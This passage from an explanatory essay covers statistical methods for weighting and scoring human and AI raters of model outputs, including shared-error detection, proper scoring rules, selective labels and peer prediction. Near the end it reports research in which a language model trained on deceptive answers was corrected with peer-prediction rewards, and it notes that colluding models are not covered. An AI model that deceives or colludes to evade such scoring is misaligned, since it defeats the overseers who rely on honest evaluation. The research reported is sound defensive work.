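Discrimination measures how sharply a judge's scores respond to quality, and a judge's influence on the result grows with the square of their discrimination. The thresholds describe how lenient the judge is. On a five-point scale, the model estimates five numbers per judge, compared with 20 for the Dawid-Skene model. Ahn proves that if quality is continuous, the Dawid-Skene model can remain less accurate than the best possible method no matter how many items are scored.

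The tests used 100 random panels of five AI judges, drawn from ten models. The table gives the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings, for sets of 50 items and for the full datasets:

| | News summaries, 50 | News summaries, all 1,600 | Dialogue, 50 | Dialogue, all 360 | Translation, 50 | Translation, all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
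| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

With 50 items, the Dawid-Skene model did worse than a plain average on all three datasets, presumably because it had too little data to estimate so many probabilities. AGORA was best throughout, but its gains were small. According to Ahn's theory, the number of items it needs to overtake the average falls with the square of how much the judges differ in reliability, so a panel whose members differ half as much needs about four times as many items. Projects that hire only well-qualified specialists may therefore need more items, since those specialists may not differ much.

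Ahn also tested simple rules based on how much the judges agreed with one another, which worked better for excluding a judge than for choosing one to rely on. Removing the judge who agreed least with the others beat the plain average in all six comparisons. Keeping only the judge who agreed most beat the plain average on the news summaries but did worse on the other two datasets.

### When two raters share a mistake

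All these methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, but raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose rater 1 is 90% accurate and makes errors independently. Raters 2 and 3 are each 70% accurate, but they learned the same wrong rule and agree with each other 95% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree only 58% of the time.

Rater 1's correlation with each of the others is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. The correlation between raters 2 and 3 is 2 × 0.95 − 1, or 0.90. The three-rater formula gives:

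a₁ = √(0.32 × 0.32 ÷ 0.90) = 0.34

a₂ = a₃ = √(0.32 × 0.90 ÷ 0.32) = 0.95

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90% | 67% |
| Rater 2 | 70% | 97% |
| Rater 3 | 70% | 97% |

The estimates reverse the true order and lead the model to assign high probabilities to wrong answers. In about 32% of cases, raters 2 and 3 agree with each other and rater 1 disagrees. Rater 1 is right in 79% of those cases, but the model gives the other two raters' answer a probability of 99.9%.

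The combined labels would be right 72% of the time, which is no worse than a majority vote. The greater damage would come if the developer dismissed rater 1, based either on these estimates or on the rule of removing whoever agrees least with the others. More cases would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

The three raters' labels can't reveal the problem. Three correlations are just enough to determine three accuracies, so the model fits perfectly, and accuracies of 67%, 97% and 97% are believable for a team with one weak rater.

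### Where shared mistakes come from

Specialists can make the same mistake for many reasons. Pharmacists who trained at the same school may have learned the same outdated dose limit. They may all read a case file that leaves out the patient's kidney function. They may also share project guidelines, and a guideline to "prefer the more cautious answer" could lead them all to approve doses too low to work. Han and Kim found that clearer instructions can raise agreement among AI judges without bringing them closer to human experts.

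A newer possibility is that several raters ask the same AI model. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. All three said that reviewers of other contractors' work are not allowed to use AI, and two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using it. One described seeing AI use "all the time". An internal document told reviewers to avoid AI detection software because it was unreliable, and to look instead for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that it prohibits language models and immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

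The investigation does not show how common AI use is, or that it led raters to make the same errors. Many of the contractors were judging ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and specialists might behave differently. But a modest amount of copying would be enough to distort the estimates. Suppose three pharmacists and an AI model are all 80% accurate, with independent errors. Pharmacist 1 never uses the model, while pharmacists 2 and 3 each copy its answer on a random half of the cases. They both copy it on a quarter of cases, which raises the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.52. The formula then estimates accuracy at 75% for pharmacist 1 and 86% for the other two. If the project also pays raters for matching their colleagues, they have more reason to copy.

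Agreement is much better at exposing careless or hostile raters. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they chose between responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random labels don't correlate with anyone else's, so a rater who chose at random would get almost no weight. Deliberately wrong labels correlate negatively with good ones, and the Dawid-Skene model can count them as evidence for the opposite answer. In Rozza and colleagues' test, the weakest model had an estimated accuracy of 23% on questions that mostly had four options, so the method counted its votes as weak evidence against the answers it chose.

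### Detecting and reducing shared mistakes

A fourth rater makes it possible to check for shared mistakes. If all four make errors independently, these three products must be equal, apart from noise:

c₁₂ × c₃₄ = c₁₃ × c₂₄ = c₁₄ × c₂₃

Suppose an independent rater with 80% accuracy joins the three in the earlier example. The first two products are both 0.08 but the last is 0.43, so some of these raters must be sharing errors. The labels don't show which ones. Raters 2 and 3 may share a mistake while raters 1 and 4 are good, or raters 1 and 4 may share one while raters 2 and 3 are excellent. Both explanations fit the labels exactly, no matter how many cases the four raters label.

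Statistical models of shared error need additional information or assumptions about who is likely to err together. Rozza and colleagues added a "lure" to each question, a wrong answer that could attract a whole group of models. In one version the groups were families of models with a common origin, and in another the lure could attract all nine models. The lure changed almost nothing when each model gave one answer. When the data were the shares of each model's eight attempts that went to each answer, the family version reduced accuracy by 0.6 points and the nine-model version reduced it by 0.4 points.

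When two models were both wrong, they still gave the same wrong answer more often than independent errors would predict, by 10.3 percentage points for models from the same family and 11.6 points for models from different families. Family was therefore a poor guide to which models would make the same mistakes. CARE, another 2026 method designed to allow for hidden influences on the judges, also brought little benefit in Ahn's tests, scoring below AGORA in all six comparisons even though AGORA assumes independence. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share.

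A developer can instead try to prevent shared errors by hiring raters from different schools, countries or employers. This seems sensible when training is the likely cause, since pharmacists who learned from different textbooks are less likely to share an outdated rule. The result for model families is a reason not to rely on this approach, however, because a tempting wrong answer may attract people of any background. Diverse training also doesn't prevent errors caused by a bad project guideline or an AI model that all the raters consult. If two countries have different dosing standards, a method that expects one correct answer may treat a legitimate difference as an error.

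The most dependable remedy is to find the correct answers for a random sample of cases and use them as seed questions. The sample can be much smaller than the one needed to rank similar raters. In the example with three raters, an audit of 30 random cases would include about nine in which raters 2 and 3 both disagreed with rater 1, and rater 1 would be right in about seven of them. Under the model's estimates, rater 1 would be right in roughly one such case in 700, so finding even two would be strong evidence that the estimates were wrong.

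Auditing only disagreements would find this problem faster, but it would miss mistakes that every rater shares. A random sample includes some cases on which everyone agreed. The audit also needs a reference standard that does not depend on the raters' beliefs, such as a blood test or a patient's outcome, because a panel of senior pharmacists who learned the same wrong rule as the raters would confirm it.

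## Scoring raters when the answer arrives late

A patient's outcome can reveal a mistake that every pharmacist on a project makes, but it may not be known for months. To use outcomes, a developer has to collect judgments in a form that can be scored against them, and allow for the many cases where the outcome is never known.

### Asking for a probability

Probabilities reveal more about a rater than plain verdicts do, but asking for them usually means rewording the question. For the rubric criterion "the recommended dose is safe for this patient", the developer could ask how likely the patient is to have a serious side effect within 90 days. If two model answers diagnose a lesion differently, the preference question could become how likely the first diagnosis is to match the biopsy. Each question needs an event, a deadline and a source that will settle it. A preference for the clearer or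 kinder answer can't be converted this way, because no later event would settle it.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (q − x)²

The Brier score is (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(r), where r is the probability the rater gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better on both. A rater who says 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The corresponding logarithmic scores are 0.22 and 1.61, respectively.

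Both are proper scoring rules, so they reward raters for reporting what they believe. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines. If a rater believes the probability is p and reports q:

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The rater can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p.

Some simpler scores fail this test. The percentage of correct verdicts gives a rater no reason to report 60% instead of 100%, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) advises against using it as the main measure. Penalising the distance between q and x is worse, because it rewards exaggeration. A rater who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.40 for saying 100%. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated forecasts of when 10,000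 products would fail. An improper score ranked a forecaster who predicted failures too early above one who used the same information correctly, while two proper scores put them in the right order.

Proper scores can rank imperfect raters differently, however much data there is, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes. Suppose pharmacists K and L each predict the same ten events, of which nine happen. K said 99% every time and L said 70%. If lower scores are better, K wins on the Brier score (0.098 against 0.130), but L wins on the logarithmic score (0.44 against 0.47), which penalizes K's one confident mistake more heavily. A developer who most wants to avoid confident mistakes might prefer the logarithmic score, but should choose the score before seeing the results.

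### Paying for honest answers

A proper score encourages honesty only if the payment is proportional to the score. A bonus for passing a threshold, or a prize for coming first, gives raters a reason to misreport, as MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?*. While leading a World Cup prediction contest with a few matches to go, MacKay protected the lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than the ones calculated for those matches. People who are behind have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate and hope for luck.

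Errors in the reference standard also distort the incentive to report honest probabilities. If the recorded outcome is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, a rater who is 95% sure gets the best expected score by reporting 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1).

Delaying payment weakens the incentive it provides. If a rater has a 5% chance of leaving the project each month, and leaving forfeits any unpaid bonus, a $10 bonus due in a year is worth 10 × 0.95¹², or about $5.40, even to someone who doesn't mind waiting. Honest reporting is still the rater's best strategy, because the delay shrinks every possible payment by the same proportion. But the rater has less reason to spend an extra half hour on a hard case.

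### Raters leave and tasks change

Many raters leave before anyone can score them. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho asked online workers to forecast the same events in five rounds, a few weeks apart. Only 175 of the 302 people in the first round took part in all five. Specialists on longer contracts may stay longer, but their scores would also take longer to arrive. A score that arrives after a rater has left can still improve the labels they produced, but it can't help decide which cases to send them.

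New raters have no track record, which forecasting researchers call the cold start problem. Developers can give them seed questions or a general test of forecasting skill. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, though a developer would still need to check that it works for pharmacists judging drug doses. Developers can also score new raters against a stand-in for the missing answer, such as their colleagues' forecasts.

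The task may also have changed by the time the scores are available. A pharmacist who was good at catching an old model's crude dosing errors may be no better than average at catching a newer model's subtle ones.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose that one rater is 85% accurate and another is 75% accurate, and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The number of resolved cases needed for each rater is:

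n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If only 5% of cases ever resolve, each rater must make about 5,000 judgments to produce 250 resolved ones. At an hour per judgment, roughly the pace of the GDPval experts, this would take two and a half years of full-time work.

A developer needs less evidence just to favour the rater who is probably better. With 50 resolved cases each, the more accurate rater would score higher about 87% of the time, though getting 50 resolved cases still takes 1,000 judgments from each rater.

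Raters who give probabilities still need to be scored on many cases. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always 10 percentage points off. For events that are about as likely as not, the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of scoring better over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. As a rule of thumb, if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 10 points, their average Brier scores over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02 to conclude that one is better. MacKay won the World Cup contest by 0.002 over 64 matches and attributes the win to luck.

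### The cases that resolve are unusual

These calculations assume that the resolved cases are a random sample. But doctors order biopsies when they suspect cancer, and clients appeal when they think they might win. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 scans. Suppose that one radiologist read them all:

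| Reading | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer | No cancer | Weight | Estimated cancers among all patients | Estimated healthy among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 1.33 | 67 | 33 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 | 10 | 50 | 350 |

The weight is 1 divided by the probability of a biopsy. Only one in ten patients with a normal reading had a biopsy, so each of those biopsies counts ten times. The weights change the radiologist's results completely:

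| | Biopsied patients only | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the radiologist caught | 91% | 57% |
| Healthy patients the radiologist cleared | 58% | 91% |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 83% |

The corrected figures depend heavily on the five cancers among patients with normal readings. If the biopsies had found two, the radiologist's detection rate would be 77%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. After the correction, its estimates were about as precise as those from a study of 100 people who all had the test.

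*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) sets out three conditions for this kind of weighting to work. The developer must know or be able to estimate each case's probability of resolving. Among cases that look the same in the records, whether a case resolves must be unrelated to its true answer. Finally, every kind of case must have some chance of resolving. For example, if no patient with a normal reading has a biopsy, there are no resolved cases with normal readings to weight.

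The condition about the records is probably the hardest to meet, because doctors act on things that nobody writes down. Suppose the 40 patients with normal readings had biopsies because their doctors felt a lump, and only 1% of the other 360 had cancer. The radiologist's true detection rate would then be about 89%, close to the uncorrected 91% and far above the "corrected" 57%.

In a study of real patients, *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models to predict from a heart tracing whether a patient would need a procedure to restore blood flow. The training data included only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. Among tested patients, the models ranked a patient who needed the procedure above one who didn't 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked a patient who went on to have a serious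 cardiac event above one who didn't 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The likely reason is that doctors tested patients with normal-looking tracings only when something else, such as symptoms, worried them. A normal tracing therefore looked more dangerous among tested patients than it was in general. The two groups were also judged by different outcomes, and a cardiac event is only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis, but that alone would hardly explain a reversal. A rater who learned from the same feedback could pick up the same false pattern, and the resolved cases would seem to confirm it.

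If selection depends on unrecorded information, the data may support only a range of possible values. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a way to calculate this range for some measures of error. In the radiology example, with no assumptions about the patients who had no biopsy, the detection rate could be anywhere from 12% to 94%. The best way to narrow the range is to obtain answers for a random sample of the cases that would otherwise stay unresolved. Doctors can't biopsy healthy people to get these answers, but they could follow a random sample for longer.

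In some cases, the outcome can never be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would otherwise have recovered. It evaluates predictions for these patients separately, against experts' guesses. This is a reasonable way to test a model, but using those guesses to test the experts themselves would be circular.

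Selective resolution can also give raters a reason to report something other than what they believe. Suppose 90% of harmful outcomes become known but only 10% of harmless ones do, and the developer scores only the resolved cases. A rater who believes the risk is 20% then gets the best expected score by reporting (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 69%. A fixed deadline solves this if the developer follows every patient, because "no serious side effect within 90 days" then counts as an answer too.

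Deadlines also let us score predictions of when something will happen. One method adds up the Brier scores for "by day 1", "by day 2" and so on, up to the deadline. Taggart and colleagues show that scores of this kind remain proper. They also show that a predicted median time can be scored, but that no such score works for a predicted average time. Their results don't cover patients who drop out of follow-up at different times.

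### Updating a rater's record

Even with a deadline, harmful outcomes often become known before safe ones. Pharmacist A from the first confusion matrix catches more unsafe answers than B, but B is more accurate overall when only 20% of answers are unsafe. If side effects appear within a month but safety takes a year to confirm, A will look 90% accurate after a month and B only 60%, but B will be ahead after a year. The developer should therefore wait until all the cases from a given period have reached their deadline before scoring any of them.

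A simple way to keep the record is to start each rater with some imaginary results and add the real ones as they arrive. Statisticians call this starting point a beta prior. Suppose that earlier raters averaged 80% and their true accuracies had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That corresponds to starting everyone with 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Estimated accuracy |
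|---|---|---|---|
| New rater | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| After 30 answers, 27 of them right | 43 | 7 | 86% |
| After 10 more, 6 of them right | 49 | 11 | 82% |

The imaginary results stop a few lucky cases from counting for too much. A rater who gets the first three right moves to 83%, not 100%. After 30 answers, an estimate of 86% still has a 95% range of roughly 75% to 94%. A developer who cares which kind of mistake a rater makes can keep separate counts for safe and unsafe cases.

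If the developer weights cases by their probability of resolving, the weighted results should count as fewer cases, because a few heavy weights make an estimate less reliable. The 115 biopsies in the radiology example are worth about 60 random ones by a standard formula (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights). If the task is changing, older judgments should also count for less. With a 10% reduction per month, a year-old judgment counts as 0.28 of a new one. The developer should measure a judgment's age from the day the rater made it, even if the answer arrived much later.

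New answers can also improve old labels, provided that the developer has kept every rater's original judgment. When a case resolves, the outcome replaces the raters' label. For cases that haven't resolved, the developer can recalculate the label from the latest accuracy estimates. Suppose that two raters disagreed about whether an answer was safe when both had an estimated accuracy of 80%, so the label was a coin flip. If later results put them at 86% and 70%, and their errors are independent, the first rater's answer now has a 72% chance of being right:

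odds = (0.86 ÷ 0.14) ÷ (0.70 ÷ 0.30) = 2.6

The developer should not count these recalculated labels as new evidence about the raters, because the labels depend on the existing estimates of the raters and would reinforce them. A model already trained on the old labels will not change until the developer retrains it on the revised ones.

### Do early scores predict later accuracy?

The best evidence comes from tournaments in which thousands of people forecast world events. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects correlations between forecasters' accuracy on one set of questions and their accuracy on another. The Good Judgment Project and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition were part of US government research programmes. The last two rows come from psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts.

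| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, random halves of the questions | 0.75 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, volunteers | 0.36 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, paid online workers | 0.54 |
| Good Judgment Project, rank in seasons 2 and 3 | 0.37 |
| Good Judgment Project, rank in seasons 3 and 4 | 0.44 |
| Tetlock's experts, calibration on short-term and long-term questions | 0.53 |
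| Tetlock's experts, telling likely from unlikely events on short-term and long-term questions | 0.44 |

Past accuracy is therefore a more useful guide than most alternatives. Measures other than accuracy, such as education, intelligence tests and time spent on the task, had a typical correlation of 0.20. But forecasters tend to lose much of an early lead. With a correlation of 0.4, a forecaster two standard deviations above average one season should be only about 0.8 above average the next. The season-to-season figures are probably the most relevant to developers, who must use last year's answers to choose this year's raters. Accuracy may also transfer poorly between subjects, since Tetlock's experts had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.39 between questions inside and outside their specialty.

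A single outcome is a noisy test of a probability. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who sensibly said 6% gets a terrible score. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, tried to reduce this noise. For each question, they used the outcomes of the other questions to find a forecaster's most accurate competitors, then scored the forecaster against the average of those competitors' predictions instead of the actual outcome.

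They tested the method on a public contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, and on 304 participants in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In each test, they scored people on 5 to 40 questions and checked how well the scores predicted ordinary accuracy on ten other questions. The new scores predicted it better than scores based directly on outcomes. The gain was smaller in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and in the public contest it shrank as the number of questions grew.

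The method could help a developer get more out of a small number of late answers, but it still needs some outcomes to identify the best raters. It also needs many people to answer the same questions. Srinivasan and colleagues found that it worked about as well with 100 forecasters as with 1,683, but specialist projects often have three to five raters per case. If the most accurate raters share a mistake, a rater who avoids it will get a worse score.

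## Scoring raters against other raters' reports

The method Srinivasan and colleagues tested still needs some outcomes. A developer who has none can use a proxy score, which compares a rater's report with a stand-in for the true answer, usually built from other raters' reports. The Dawid-Skene model also works without known answers, but developers can use proxy scores to set raters' pay as well as to decide whom to trust. The scores therefore have to work even when raters know about them and try to raise them.

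### An unbiased stand-in

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replaced the outcome in the Brier score with an estimate of the event's probability. The rater still reports a probability:

proxy score = (q − z)²

Here q is the rater's probability and z is the estimate, or proxy. The proxy can be wrong on any single case as long as it is unbiased, which means that it equals the true probability p on average. In that case:

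expected proxy score = (q − p)² + variance of the proxy

The expected Brier score has the same form, except that p(1 − p) replaces the variance of the proxy. The rater can't change either term, so if two raters judge the same cases, the expected gap between them is the same on both scores, and so is their order. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of causing a side effect, pharmacist M says 30%, pharmacist N says 50%, and the proxy is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. Their expected proxy scores are 0.01 and 0.05, and their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.25, so M is ahead by 0.04 on both.

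A biased proxy can reverse the raters' ranking. If the other pharmacists all learned an outdated figure and the proxy is always 50%, N gets a perfect score of 0 and M gets 0.04. A rater who knew about the bias would also have a reason to report 50%.

For their proxy, Witkowski and colleagues took the average forecast, a, and pushed it towards 0% or 100%:

proxy = a² ÷ (a² + (1 − a)²)

An average of 70% becomes 84%. This makes sense if the raters have separate evidence that points the same way, because together they know more than any one of them. It makes less sense if they all read the same case file.

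The team tested the method on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, with about 58 forecasts per question. They tried to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs who had answered many of the same questions. With 30 questions, proxy scores picked the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy scores did slightly better, presumably because single outcomes are noisy.

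The proxy included each forecaster's own forecast, which hardly matters among 58 forecasts. In a panel of three, a rater's own rating would make up a third of the average, so a developer should leave it out when scoring that rater.

### One colleague's label, corrected for errors

An unbiased proxy is hard to find. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, showed that a biased one will do if the developer knows its error rates. Their method picks one colleague at random and scores the rater's probability against that colleague's label. (If the colleague gave a probability, the method draws a label at random with that probability.) It then corrects for the colleague's mistakes:

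score if the colleague says "unsafe" = [(1 − f) × S₁ − m × S₀] ÷ (1 − m − f)

score if the colleague says "safe" = [(1 − m) × S₀ − f × S₁] ÷ (1 − m − f)

S₁ is the Brier score the rater would get if the answer were unsafe, and S₀ is the score if it were safe. The colleague misses a share m of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones.

Suppose that the colleague is pharmacist A from the first confusion matrix, who misses 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. A rater who says that an answer is 80% likely to be unsafe has an S₁ of 0.04 and an S₀ of 0.64. The corrected scores are:

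colleague says "unsafe": (0.7 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.64) ÷ 0.6 = −0.06

colleague says "safe": (0.9 × 0.64 − 0.3 × 0.04) ÷ 0.6 = 0.94

If the answer is unsafe, A says so 90% of the time, and the rater's expected score is 0.9 × (−0.06) + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.04. If it is safe, the expected score is 0.3 × (−0.06) + 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.64. Both match the true Brier scores.

The correction makes individual scores noisier. The two possible scores are 1.00 apart here, compared with 0.60 when scoring against real outcomes. If the colleague made each kind of mistake 40% of the time, the scores would be 3.00 apart, and the developer would need many more cases to rank raters.

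The developer can estimate the error rates from how often one, two or three randomly chosen colleagues call the same answer unsafe. This method requires at least three reports per case and, like the three-rater formula, assumes that the raters' errors are conditionally independent. The developer must also know whether more than half of the answers are unsafe, to rule out every label being backwards.

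Under these conditions, honesty is a rater's best strategy whatever their colleagues do, provided each rater treats all cases the same way. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) showed that if everyone always gives the same label, the estimated error rates add up to 1. The method treats such labels as uninformative and gives everyone a score of zero.

### Tests on 14 forecasting datasets

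Liu and colleagues compared these scores with forecasters' true accuracy in 14 datasets: four from the Good Judgment Project, three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and seven from studies at MIT. The surrogate scores correlated above 0.8 with the true Brier scores in nine datasets. They understated forecasters' errors by about 20%, which matters little for ranking people but would mislead a developer checking whether each person meets a fixed standard.

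Specialist projects have far fewer raters per case than most of these datasets, so the team also tried samples with only four or five forecasts per question. The surrogate scores still had a correlation above 0.5 in more than half of the datasets. But proxy scores now exceeded 0.8 more often than surrogate scores did, so proxy scoring, the simpler method, may be safer for small panels.

Identifying the very best forecasters was harder. Only 40% of those whom the surrogate scores placed in the top 10% were actually in it. That is four times the rate expected by chance, but most of the people a developer promoted on this basis would not be among the true top 10%.

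Even so, relying on high scorers can improve the combined forecast. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, averaged only the forecasters with the best surrogate scores on each question, keeping the top 10%, or ten people if that was more. In eight of the 14 datasets this was significantly better than averaging everyone, and in one it was significantly worse. It reduced the Brier score by a third in the first Good Judgment dataset and by two thirds in one of the MIT studies, but raised it by 10% in another. Choosing people by their true accuracy, which a developer wouldn't know at the time, was significantly better in 13 datasets.

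The method would probably work less well in specialist domains than these results suggest. In the seven datasets from the two forecasting programmes, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions, so other people's forecasts were a very good proxy for the truth. A panel of three to five specialists is also too small to select a top ten from.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction pays raters for agreeing with a colleague more often than chance would predict. Raters need to report only a label. In Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh's 2013 version, a rater earns a bonus for matching a colleague's label on the same case and is penalized for matching the colleague's label on a different case.

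Suppose that 20% of answers are unsafe and that two pharmacists each judge 80% of safe and unsafe answers correctly, with independent errors. The table shows how often they match under four strategies, with the last column proportional to their pay:

| What both pharmacists do | Match on the same case | Match on different cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | 56.5% | 11.5 points |
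| Always say "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they think | 68% | 56.5% | 11.5 points |
| Flag the longer half of the answers | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

If the developer paid only for agreement, both pharmacists would earn the most by always saying "safe". The penalty removes that incentive and also deters either pharmacist from doing this alone. But it can't distinguish honest labels from reversed ones, and it pays the pharmacists over four times as much for judging answers by their length as for judging them by their safety.

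Preferences need a different version of this scoring, because some pairs of answers are much easier to judge than others, so a verdict on another pair is a poor measure of chance agreement. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) solves this by adding a third answer. A rater who prefers answer X to Y earns a bonus if a second rater prefers Z to Y, and pays a penalty if a third rater prefers Z to X. If X is better than Y, the bonus is more likely than the penalty. In data on people's tastes in sushi and music, honest reports earned more than dishonest ones. The method assumes that raters judge answers on roughly one shared scale, which is doubtful if one lawyer cares most about accuracy and another about usefulness.

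Bonuses for passing a threshold are a problem here, as they are for proper scores. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that without strong assumptions, no existing method guarantees honesty when pay isn't proportional to the score. They propose a method that does guarantee it for yes-or-no labels.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends considering such payments for RLHF, because raters may be inattentive or strategic. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to score language models instead of people. They rewarded a model's answer for helping a small second model predict other models' answers. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most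 of the lost accuracy, although the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

In the retraining experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers was instructed to deceive. The result therefore shows that peer prediction can expose a dishonest minority, but not that it would work if most of the models made the same mistake. Qiu and colleagues' proofs also do not cover models that collude.

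### Asking what everyone else will say

A rater who knows something most colleagues don't may also know they are in the minority. In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed using this knowledge to choose an answer. Each rater reports an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which more raters gave than the group predicted.

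Suppose that ten pharmacists judge a dose that is within the usual limit but dangerous with another drug the patient takes. Three have read a recent warning about the combination:

| Pharmacists | Answer | Predicted share saying "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Seven who have not read the warning | Safe | 10% |
| Three who have read it | Unsafe | 20% |

On average, the raters predict that 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13% will say "unsafe", but 30% do. "Unsafe" is therefore surprisingly popular, so the rule selects the three experts' answer over the majority's.

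Suppose instead that the warning came from a study with faked data and that the dose is safe. The answers and predictions could be the same, and the rule would again choose "unsafe". The rule detects a minority with information that the others didn't expect, whether or not that information is true. It can also miss a minority that is right. If the warning were genuine and well known, but most pharmacists wrongly dismissed it, they might predict that 40% would say "unsafe". If only 30% did, "unsafe" would be less popular than predicted, and the rule would choose "safe".

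When Wang and colleagues ran the rule on the seven MIT datasets, it beat majority vote in five. The table compares its results with the majority-vote figures that Liu and colleagues report:

| Questions | People | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, first group | 51 | 58% | 74% |
| State capitals, second group | 32 | 76% | 90% |
| State capitals, third group | 33 | 74% | 84% |
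| Trivia | 39 | 61% | 55% |
| Skin lesions, judged by dermatologists | 25 | 68% | 74% |
| Art prices, first group | 20 | 62% | 66% |
| Art prices, second group | 20 | 72% | 70% |

The biggest gains were on questions about state capitals, where many people wrongly name the largest city and those who know better can guess that others will make this mistake. The rule is risky for small panels because one careless rater could overrule two careful ones. With three raters, a single vote for "unsafe" is 33% of the total, so "unsafe" wins whenever its average predicted share is lower than that.

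Prelec had introduced a related way to score individuals, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Raters report the same two things, and their score has two parts:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share of the rater's own answer) + score for predicting the shares

In the example, the three pharmacists who said "unsafe" get 0.86 each and the other seven get −0.37. These scores use the geometric mean of the predictions. Raters can expect to score best by answering honestly, because people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than others do, and so should expect it to be surprisingly popular. The proof requires a large group with shared background beliefs. In a group of ten, three raters who colluded could make almost any answer win by voting for it and predicting that nobody else would. The three who believed the warning would still get the highest scores if it was false.

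### Predicting a skilled group's forecast

In reciprocal scoring, raters predict only what another group will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that can never be settled, such as how many lives a policy would have saved. The organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups, and each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, each forecaster's best prediction of that median is their own best estimate of the answer.

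The team first tested whether this motivates people as well as real outcomes do. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three conditions and asked all of them to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One condition offered $100 prizes for coming closest to the outcomes, another for coming closest to the forecasts of an expert panel, and the third gave out prizes at random. The table shows the median error in each condition on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

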